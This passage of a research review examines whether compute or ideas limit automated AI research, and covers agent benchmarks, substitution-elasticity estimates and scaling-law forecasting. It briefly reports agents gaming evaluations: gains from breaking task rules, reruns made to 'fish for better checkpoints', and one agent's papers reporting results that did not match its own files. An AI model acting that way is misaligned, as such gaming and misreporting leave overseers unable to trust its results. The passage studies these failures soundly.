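| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also thinks its set-up used chips inefficiently, though it doubts that a better one would have raised the final speed much. A bigger limitation is that each run in the speedrun takes under two minutes. When tests are this quick, ideas are bound to look scarce by comparison, and the same people might be short of tests instead if each one took a month.

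### Trying to match a human discovery

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents faced a more open problem. They had to invent a post-training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

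Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models spent part of their compute repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This fits well with a shortage of ideas, since an agent with a promising untested idea would have had a better use for the compute.

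A follow-up complicates that reading, because newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. These agents had the idea and thousands of dollars of compute, so they lacked the skill to make it work. The budget test can't distinguish a lack of skill from a shortage of ideas, because gains stop early in both cases.

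InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, SDPO. This is a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have matched it either. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

### Faster chips, no better papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, argue that compute was not the bottleneck for their agents. Their system, ResearchArena, gave each agent a broad computer science topic and left it to find an idea, run experiments and write a paper. The three agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Kimi Code with K2.5. Each made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 per paper.

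An AI reviewer that saw only the finished text rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Scores dropped when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. All three agents were weakest in experimental rigour. About half the papers had too little evidence, such as results from one small dataset or a single random seed, and many of Kimi Code's papers reported results that didn't match its own files.

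Zhang and colleagues then repeated the eight topics that needed a GPU, using Codex and H100s instead of the slower A6000. The average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale where acceptance required an 8. They conclude that Codex's experimental design was the limiting factor.

The rerun supports this only weakly. It covered one agent and 24 papers, and AI models did the scoring. The paper lists the new hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so the size of the increase is unclear. Codex also planned fewer than six experiments per paper, and faster chips don't help an agent that plans so few. The low number does support the broader point, though, because Codex's papers often had too little evidence even though it could have run more experiments.

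### Ideas that look better than they are

Proposals from AI models can also make good ideas look more plentiful than they are. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI model. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source, then scored the results out of ten. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

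| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ones on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more. They ended up slightly lower, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

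Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. When they saw the results, they found that it didn't, or noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. Some AI proposals had also promised studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring. Excluding the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusion.

The scores before and after were only weakly related. A laboratory that ran the highest-rated proposals would have chosen mostly AI ideas and gained nothing by it. The human ideas were not very successful either, since a 5 for effectiveness meant mixed results with small gains. The study covers only new ways of prompting language models. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so today's models may do better.

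Testing can improve ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that turns AI-written ideas into code and runs them. With recent Claude models, it did so for over 90% of ideas about pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a search found a post-training recipe better than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, within ten rounds by using the results of each round to propose ideas for the next. If agents need results to come up with better ideas, a lack of testing explains part of the apparent shortage of ideas.

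### Why a million copies may think alike

An AI company can run many copies of a model, but the copies have the same weights and so tend to produce the same ideas. Models generate text partly at random, so the copies' answers differ, but the most likely ideas still keep coming up. In ResearchArena, Claude Code wrote three separate papers on compiler optimisation and called the method "ShapleyPass" in two of them.

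Repetition builds up quickly as more copies of a model propose ideas. Suppose the model can propose 10 obvious ideas and 1,000 less obvious ones, and each copy proposes one idea, with a 50% chance that it is one of the obvious ones.

| Copies | Different ideas proposed, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 404 |
| 10,000 | 1,003 |
| 100,000 | 1,010 |

The last 90,000 copies add seven ideas. A laboratory could get more variety by giving the copies different material to read, different instructions or a list of what others have tried.

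Sharing results seems to help in practice. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of research agents that kept improving with more compute as long as new attempts built on the best earlier ones. When agents worked in parallel without sharing anything, they soon stopped improving, at a level no higher than a single GPU could reach.

Trammell's argument about parallel research starts from the problem that researchers can duplicate each other's work. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have. In standard growth models, each doubling of researchers nevertheless speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

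Written as a formula, the limit that Trammell proposes is:

effective research = min(research inputs, capacity to use them in parallel)

Suppose research inputs and the capacity to use them start out equal, but inputs double every six months and capacity doubles every year. After three years inputs have grown 64-fold and capacity eightfold, so seven eighths of the inputs add nothing. Effective research still doubles every year, which may be enough for progress to accelerate, but more slowly than the growth in inputs suggests.

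Forecasters often assess the chance of an intelligence explosion by checking whether algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, they infer that progress would accelerate once AI researchers could improve their own algorithms. Trammell accepts that slower improvement in the past would count against an explosion, but says that faster improvement isn't enough to show one would occur. Past research teams were small enough for coordination to keep up, which may not be true of a population of AI researchers that grows much faster.

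Trammell considers the similarity between copies of today's AI models a severe limitation, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This limitation may not last, because developers can change neural networks far more easily than human brains and could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones. Nobody has measured how much the added variety would help.

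### Growing backlogs of hypotheses

Scientists in other fields report something closer to Weitzman's picture. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

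A growing backlog doesn't show that the ideas in it are good. If a scientist thinks of 20 hypotheses a year and tests 10, the backlog grows by 10. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 100, the backlog grows by 90, even if the extra 80 are useless. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that it hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering because scientists bothered to list them, but this offers little reassurance given the results of Si and colleagues. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which would fill a backlog with obvious ideas.

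Many of these scientists work with chemicals, animals or patients, so their bottleneck is physical experiments. Codreanu expects faster progress in computational fields, where the whole cycle from hypothesis to result can run on computers, but lists access to compute as one of the remaining constraints.

### How long the shortage might last

Anthropic agrees that its models still fall short in judgement. It says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. But it expects this advantage to shrink, citing the increase described above in how often its models choose a better next step than a researcher who had taken a wrong turn.

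The company also argues that great ideas matter less than people think, because discoveries like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its models are already good at this kind of work. In a standard test of speeding up code that trains a small model, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

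METR's results are a reason for some caution about this argument. By March 2026 people had already made the NanoGPT speedrun about 30 times as fast as it was at the start, and Opus 4.8 could add only 1.5%. Even small improvements need ideas once the easy ones are gone. The code in Anthropic's test must still lack many known improvements, because a person can make it four times as fast within a day. Frontier laboratories have already made most of the obvious improvements to their own training methods, so the speedrun is probably the better comparison for them.

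Agents have done better on newer problems with a clear score. In the safety project that Anthropic's agents ran largely by themselves, the goal was to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. After about a week's work, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also found that giving agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results, so the agents weren't short of ideas on those problems, where tests took little compute.

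The newest models may also make better use of large budgets. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the machine-learning benchmark FrontierML when they had more compute and data. By the budget test, these models had not run out of ideas at the smaller budget. But because data and compute increased together, the scores don't show how much of the gain came from running more experiments.

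## Estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

The three views disagree about what would happen if a laboratory had far more research labour but no more chips. Much of the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. The usual figure of 0.7 comes from manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from the choices of AI companies. They measured experiment compute in two ways, and got an estimate far above 1 with one measure and close to zero with the other.

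### What an explosion requires

Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic progress with an equation in which A is algorithmic efficiency:

improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(E, L)^λ

F is the constant-elasticity formula introduced earlier, which combines experiment compute, E, with research labour, L. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling both inputs speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

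Suppose an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. A laboratory with inference compute K can run A × K/c copies of it, where c reflects how much compute one copy needs. Better algorithms therefore let the laboratory run more copies, which find still better algorithms. If the chips and the human staff stay fixed, this loop leads to an explosion only under the following conditions, where α is the weight of compute in F.

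| σ | Condition for an explosion | Effect of unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Experiments run short and F stops growing |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | F keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of researchers |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | F eventually grows as fast as the number of researchers |

If φ were above 1, ideas would get easier to find as algorithms improved, and a fixed number of human researchers could cause a software intelligence explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 practically rules out such an explosion.

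Even the difference between σ = 1 and a slightly higher value matters. Economists often combine the two exponents into the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For language models, Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, by Whitfill and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires returns above 1, and the whole range meets that condition. If σ is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With a labour weight of one third, the estimate of 1.89 becomes 0.63, which is too low, and the top of the range, 3.21, becomes 1.07, which is just high enough.

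These conditions describe the very long run. By the formula, a laboratory with σ = 0.91 and equal weights could still work about 17 times as fast with 900 times the labour. A σ slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large speed-up.

### How budgets reveal σ

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the way companies responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to do its research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee. How much more depends on how well compute can replace people. If w is the wage and r the price of a unit of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies:

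ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

σ is the slope of a graph of compute per employee against the price ratio, with both on logarithmic scales. The table shows what a company would do if compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages.

| σ | Compute per employee | Spending on compute per dollar of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
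| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

A company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute as compute gets cheaper therefore has a σ above 1.

The method's great advantage is that it needs no measure of research progress. But it assumes that companies know what an extra researcher or chip is worth to them, and can hire as many researchers and buy as many chips as they like at going rates.

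### Four companies and two definitions

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years (one company in one year), although the stated periods add up to only 25.

Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu used financial statements for average wages at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and estimated the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental price of the chips each company was probably using by the amount of computation those chips can do. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

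In the first version of the analysis, E is simply the amount of experiment compute. The second version replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

N = x × E/T

Here T is the company's training compute, and x is larger if smaller runs are enough. If runs a thousandth of frontier size teach a company as much as full-sized ones, x is 1,000. With this definition, the regression gains an extra term:

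ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

Both versions remove lasting differences between companies, so the estimates depend on how each company changed over time.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Only price changes that local wages predict | 2.77 | 0.13 |
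| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, because it would mean that companies shift away from an input when it gets cheaper. But the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. The estimate of 2.58 has standard errors of 0.34 and 0.66, respectively. Even with the larger standard errors, the two main estimates stay on opposite sides of 1.

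The first estimate implies that laboratories can easily replace compute with labour, while the second implies that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with them.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

The answers differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose wages stay constant, computation becomes ten times cheaper, the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold, and a company increases its experiment compute per employee 100-fold.

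| | Counted as raw compute | Counted as near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | falls to a tenth | rises 100-fold |
| Units per employee | rise 100-fold | fall to a tenth |
| Spending per employee | rises 10-fold | rises 10-fold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

The company's spending is the same in both columns. If it is buying computation, it is spending more on something that has become cheaper, which suggests that it is replacing people with compute. Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive, so if it is buying those, the higher spending suggests that it can't do without them.

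Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second version: σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10 when they added training compute to the regression, but it should have stayed about the same if the first version were correct. This argument is weak because they had no data that measured experiment compute separately from training compute.

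### Experiment compute as a fixed third of training compute

The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore set E to one third of T for every company in every year. They call this a significant limitation and warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because it essentially assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

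The problem is even worse than that warning suggests. If E is always T/3, the outcome in both regressions is:

ln(E/L) = ln(T) − ln(L) − ln(3)

The second regression also controls for the log of training compute, ln(T). With T held fixed, the outcome can vary only through headcount, L, so the estimate of −0.10 means that headcount was about 0.1% higher when the price ratio was 1% higher. The estimate contains no information about how many experiments companies ran.

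For example, suppose a company's training compute stays the same from one year to the next, while compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, staff numbers grow by 10%, and experiment compute triples. Experiment compute per employee has grown by a factor of 2.7, which implies a σ of about 1.4. But the study's data would show no change in experiment compute, so the amount per employee would appear to fall by 9%, giving a σ of −0.14.

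This also defeats the argument for preferring the second version. Adding training compute was almost certain to change σ, because training compute is already part of the outcome. For the same reason, the fact that the second regression accounts for 98% of the variation is not good evidence that the model is right.

The first estimate has a related weakness, since it measures how training compute per employee changed with prices. Companies made their training runs much larger over these years because larger models performed better. They would probably have done so even if compute couldn't replace any researchers, so 2.58 may be weak evidence about research.

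The assumption that the ratio stayed constant matters much more than its exact value of one third, because any other constant would give the same σ. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research compute from training compute. If everything except the final runs of released models counts as research, OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was about 9 to 1, not 1 to 3. The figures from Denain and Wu imply ratios of about 3 to 1 at MiniMax and 7 to 1 at Z.ai.

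The ratio of experiment compute to training compute does appear to change. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, while OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was projected to nearly double. At the Allen Institute for AI, development's share of compute grew from about half to 82%, raising the ratio from about 1 to 4.6. Both examples are more recent than most of the study's data, so they don't show what happened from 2014 to 2024. But if experiment compute had grown relative to training compute in proportion to the price ratio, both estimates of σ would be too low by exactly 1, and the second would be 0.90 instead of −0.10.

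### Other objections to the estimates

Whitfill and Wu also caution that their data cover only four companies and that much of the variation comes from the general growth of training compute. They add that another factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, may have raised both wages and the use of compute.

The model also treats all labour as equal in quality. As with the manufacturing estimates, even an exact value of σ for these years might therefore not apply to AI researchers far better than anyone a company could hire.

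Readers of an early version questioned whether the companies were free to choose the cheapest mix. One guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. A company may be unable to train and manage new staff any faster, may buy chips partly to serve customers, or may pay its staff largely in shares that have risen enormously in value. In each case, the wages and rents in the data would poorly measure what limited the company's choices.

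Another reader calculated that the study's figures imply OpenAI's research compute cost about $30 million, whereas the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. If the data missed the same proportion of spending every year, the estimate of σ would be unaffected, but a gap this large makes it hard to trust that the proportion was constant.

### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

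Better algorithms let researchers run the same test with less compute, so experiments have become cheaper much faster than chips have. In reply to this objection, Whitfill repeated the first regression on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and the estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The published paper calls the adjusted results qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the estimate moved from above the paper's own threshold for an explosion to below it.

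However, the adjustment seems incomplete. If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute costs half as much, but each company also has twice as much of it. The new regression adjusts the price but not the amount.

A rough correction assumes that every quantity grew at a steady rate. The two estimates then imply that compute per employee grew about 4.1-fold a year and the ratio of wages to compute prices about 1.7-fold. Doubling every eight months means 2.8-fold growth a year, and multiplying both growth rates by 2.8 gives a σ of about 1.5. Accounting for better algorithms therefore probably brings the first estimate closer to 1, but not below it.

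Experiments that need less compute also change the conditions for an explosion. Suppose a better algorithm lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to F then double, so F doubles whatever σ is. An explosion now requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, even if labour and compute are strong complements. Whitfill also found that if the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates, the slower one becomes the bottleneck when σ is below 1.

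This escape from the bottleneck works only if researchers can keep testing ideas at a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments they can run. Whether an explosion happens may therefore depend more on how large the experiments need to be than on σ.

The estimates have so far had little influence on forecasts. Tadepalli reads them as allowing research labour and compute to be anything from perfect complements to substitutes, and instead uses a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings "inconclusive" in September 2026. They also said it remains unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow.

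### Trials with random budgets

Whitfill and Ho argued in 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data and should start running experiments. They proposed, among other things, giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how many software improvements they find. Laboratories normally give more chips to their strongest teams and most promising projects, so without random budgets, a comparison would attribute to compute some of the success that came from the people or the ideas.

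They also proposed testing how well improvements from small training runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. They acknowledged that tests at frontier scale need enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

As of late 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a trial that randomly allocates labour and compute. In September, Cunningham and colleagues listed such trials among the data they would like laboratories to collect, but noted that they are expensive. The closest existing tests are of AI agents, but METR's speedrun test and the FrontierML benchmark varied total spending, or compute and data together, rather than the balance between labour and compute.

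Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. Laboratories could run the trial with AI agents instead of people, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The following speed-ups, which the formula predicts for equal weights and fixed compute, show how informative such answers could be.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
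|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

A survey asking managers about doubling research labour could detect a σ close to zero, but managers could hardly tell a speed-up of 1.33 from one of 1.46. To distinguish between other values of σ, a trial would have to change the amount of labour far more, which is practical only with AI agents. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so if 100 copies achieved little more than one, the cause might be duplication and not a lack of compute.

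A trial with people would also have to stop the teams from sharing results, or those with few chips would benefit from the discoveries of those with many. It would have to last long enough for teams to adapt their methods to their compute budgets, because researchers used to having plenty of chips may do badly in the first month with few and much better by the sixth.

### Laboratories with fewer chips

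Differences between companies provide weaker evidence. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million on R&D compute over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025. OpenAI spent roughly 23 to 35 times as much in 2024. If laboratories like these made nearly as much progress as OpenAI, that would suggest good researchers can make up for a severe shortage of chips.

DeepSeek is the best-known example. Epoch AI notes that it seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, within months and with less training compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates make almost no use of this comparison, because their data cover DeepSeek for only two years and their method removes any lasting difference between DeepSeek and its richer competitors.

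But catching up takes fewer experiments than leading. OpenAI had already shown that this kind of reasoning model was worth building. If one idea in 50 succeeds, a follower that knows which one can skip the other 49. Even if it needs ten runs to work out details the leader kept secret, it runs 10 experiments instead of 50. DeepSeek's success therefore doesn't show that its researchers could have found the idea first with so little compute.

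Followers can also benefit from the leaders' experiments without paying for them by training on the output of the leaders' models, a method known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even if a company understood a competitor's new model the day it was released, training its own version might take three months, and the competitor would keep improving in the meantime. Companies that copy also need to run many experiments. Final training runs took a minority of R&D compute at both Z.ai and MiniMax, and MiniMax's share could be as low as 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded.

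It would be more informative to compare how much compute laboratories use to discover methods that nobody else has. People with few chips can find a valuable method, as they did with the optimiser Muon, but it took a laboratory with many more chips to show that Muon worked in a large model.

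## Whether small experiments predict results at large scale

Muon's inventors needed few chips because runs lasting seconds or minutes were enough to show its promise. If most good ideas show their promise in such small runs, a fixed stock of chips can test many ideas. A laboratory with enough experiment compute for ten frontier training runs could instead run 1,000 tests at a hundredth of the compute each, or 10,000 at a thousandth. If one idea in 50 is an improvement, the 1,000 tests would find 20 improvements and the 10,000 would find 200, provided the small tests always correctly predicted results at full scale.

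Small tests can be useful even if they are often wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 ideas are good, and a test at a thousandth of frontier compute is right 80% of the time. The laboratory repeats every success at a hundredth of frontier compute, where results are reliable. For every 1,000 ideas, the small tests pass 16 good ones and 196 useless ones. The small tests use as much compute as one frontier run, and the 212 repeats use as much as 2.1 frontier runs. A budget of ten frontier runs therefore covers about 3,200 ideas and finds 51 improvements, compared with 20 if the laboratory tested every idea at a hundredth from the start.

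This calculation assumes that the errors are random. An idea that works only in large models would fail the small test every time, so the laboratory would never learn that the idea works.

### Fitting curves through small runs

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably as the models grow. The usual formula for such a scaling law, popularised by a DeepMind team in 2022, is:

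loss = ε + a/p^b + c/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and ε is the loss that no model can get below. Researchers train models of several sizes, choose the values of ε, a, b, c and k that best fit the results, and use them to predict the loss of a much larger model. For example, if the loss above ε is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 in three runs that each use ten times the compute of the one before, the next two should give about 0.51 and 0.41.

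The early curves also led developers to build models that were too large for their training data, because the 2020 study had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. The 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and how to tune each run, which matter most in small models.

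Forecasts from small experiments can now be very accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in its Delphi suite, reports a forecast that the developers registered before their largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

A forecast with an error of 0.2% could confirm a change that saves a fifth of the compute, but not one that saves 3%. In the earlier comparison of Muon with AdamW, halving the compute needed was equivalent to lowering the loss by 2–4%, so an error of 0.2% in the loss is equivalent to about 4–7% of the compute. Comparing two methods also requires two curves, and one successful forecast doesn't show how often others fail.

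Lourie and colleagues argue that small runs are considered poor predictors of large ones mainly because researchers tune them too little. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the curves against models with up to 268 million. They found no reliable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The curve was rough with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

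Small models need a lot of tuning because few settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all fail to come close 72% of the time in the smaller model and 27% of the time in the larger one. Since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, 256 runs would cost at most about $500 at $2 an hour.

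Lourie and colleagues used this method to test where to place normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Their small runs correctly showed that, as models grow, placing it before each layer's main calculation works better than placing it after. The field had taken years to settle this question, but Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate exact losses. The method covers only changes to the model, and they expect changes to the data to need different techniques.

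### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A laboratory also needs good settings for the large run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, the paper that proposed Muon-SW, notes that developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, so they can't search for the best learning rate at that scale.

One solution is to fit a formula for how the best learning rate changes as models and datasets grow. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) contrasts this with maximal update parametrisation, or µP, which aims to keep that rate constant. Under µP, developers adjust the starting weights and step sizes to each layer's width, so that an update has a similar effect in narrow and wide networks. They can then find the best learning rate on a small model and use it in a large one.

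In an early demonstration, researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reported that with the Muon optimizer, the best learning rate stayed the same from 240 million to 8 billion parameters.

Deeper networks and longer runs need their own corrections. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for a variant of Muon fell from 0.016 to 0.008 between 8 and 24 layers without a correction, but stayed at about 0.014 to 0.016 with one. Longer runs also work better with smaller learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that µP helps mainly early in training, unless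 developers also adjust weight decay.

These methods make a large run more likely to succeed, but they don't show whether a new network design will still beat the old one in a larger model. *Towards Guided Descent* lists design choices, batch size and training length among the things that may not carry over.

### What published innovations cost to develop

The best evidence that small tests suffice comes from the history of methods developers now use. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments for each one.

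The table converts some of these estimates into today's prices, assuming H100s that run at 40% of their theoretical speed and cost $2 an hour.

| Innovation | Year | Operations | Approximate cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $24 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $56 |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to represent word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $130 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $860 |
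| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $150,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only part of the network for each token | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $170,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $530,000 |

About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide. Nine took almost no compute because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without a full training run.

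Compute per innovation is rising, but more slowly than the size of the largest training runs. Barnett found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that took a significant amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At these rates, the compute behind a typical innovation shrinks by about 38% a year relative to a large training run. This is evidence against the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

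The catalogue, however, covers only the paper that introduced each successful method. It omits failed attempts, earlier research, later tests at larger scale, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnett therefore calls the figures a lower bound on the compute researchers actually used, though the researchers might have managed with less if they had been more careful.

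Confirming a small-scale result at a larger scale can take far more compute than the original experiment. At the pace of late 2025, one NanoGPT speedrun using the Muon optimizer takes roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training Moonlight, the model that confirmed Muon worked at a larger scale, took about 10²³, or more than 200,000 times as many. A laboratory probably wouldn't risk a frontier run on Muon without that confirmation.

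### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has had less reliable forecasting methods than pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours developing one. They measured the share of maths problems a model solved as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

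C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the model's starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

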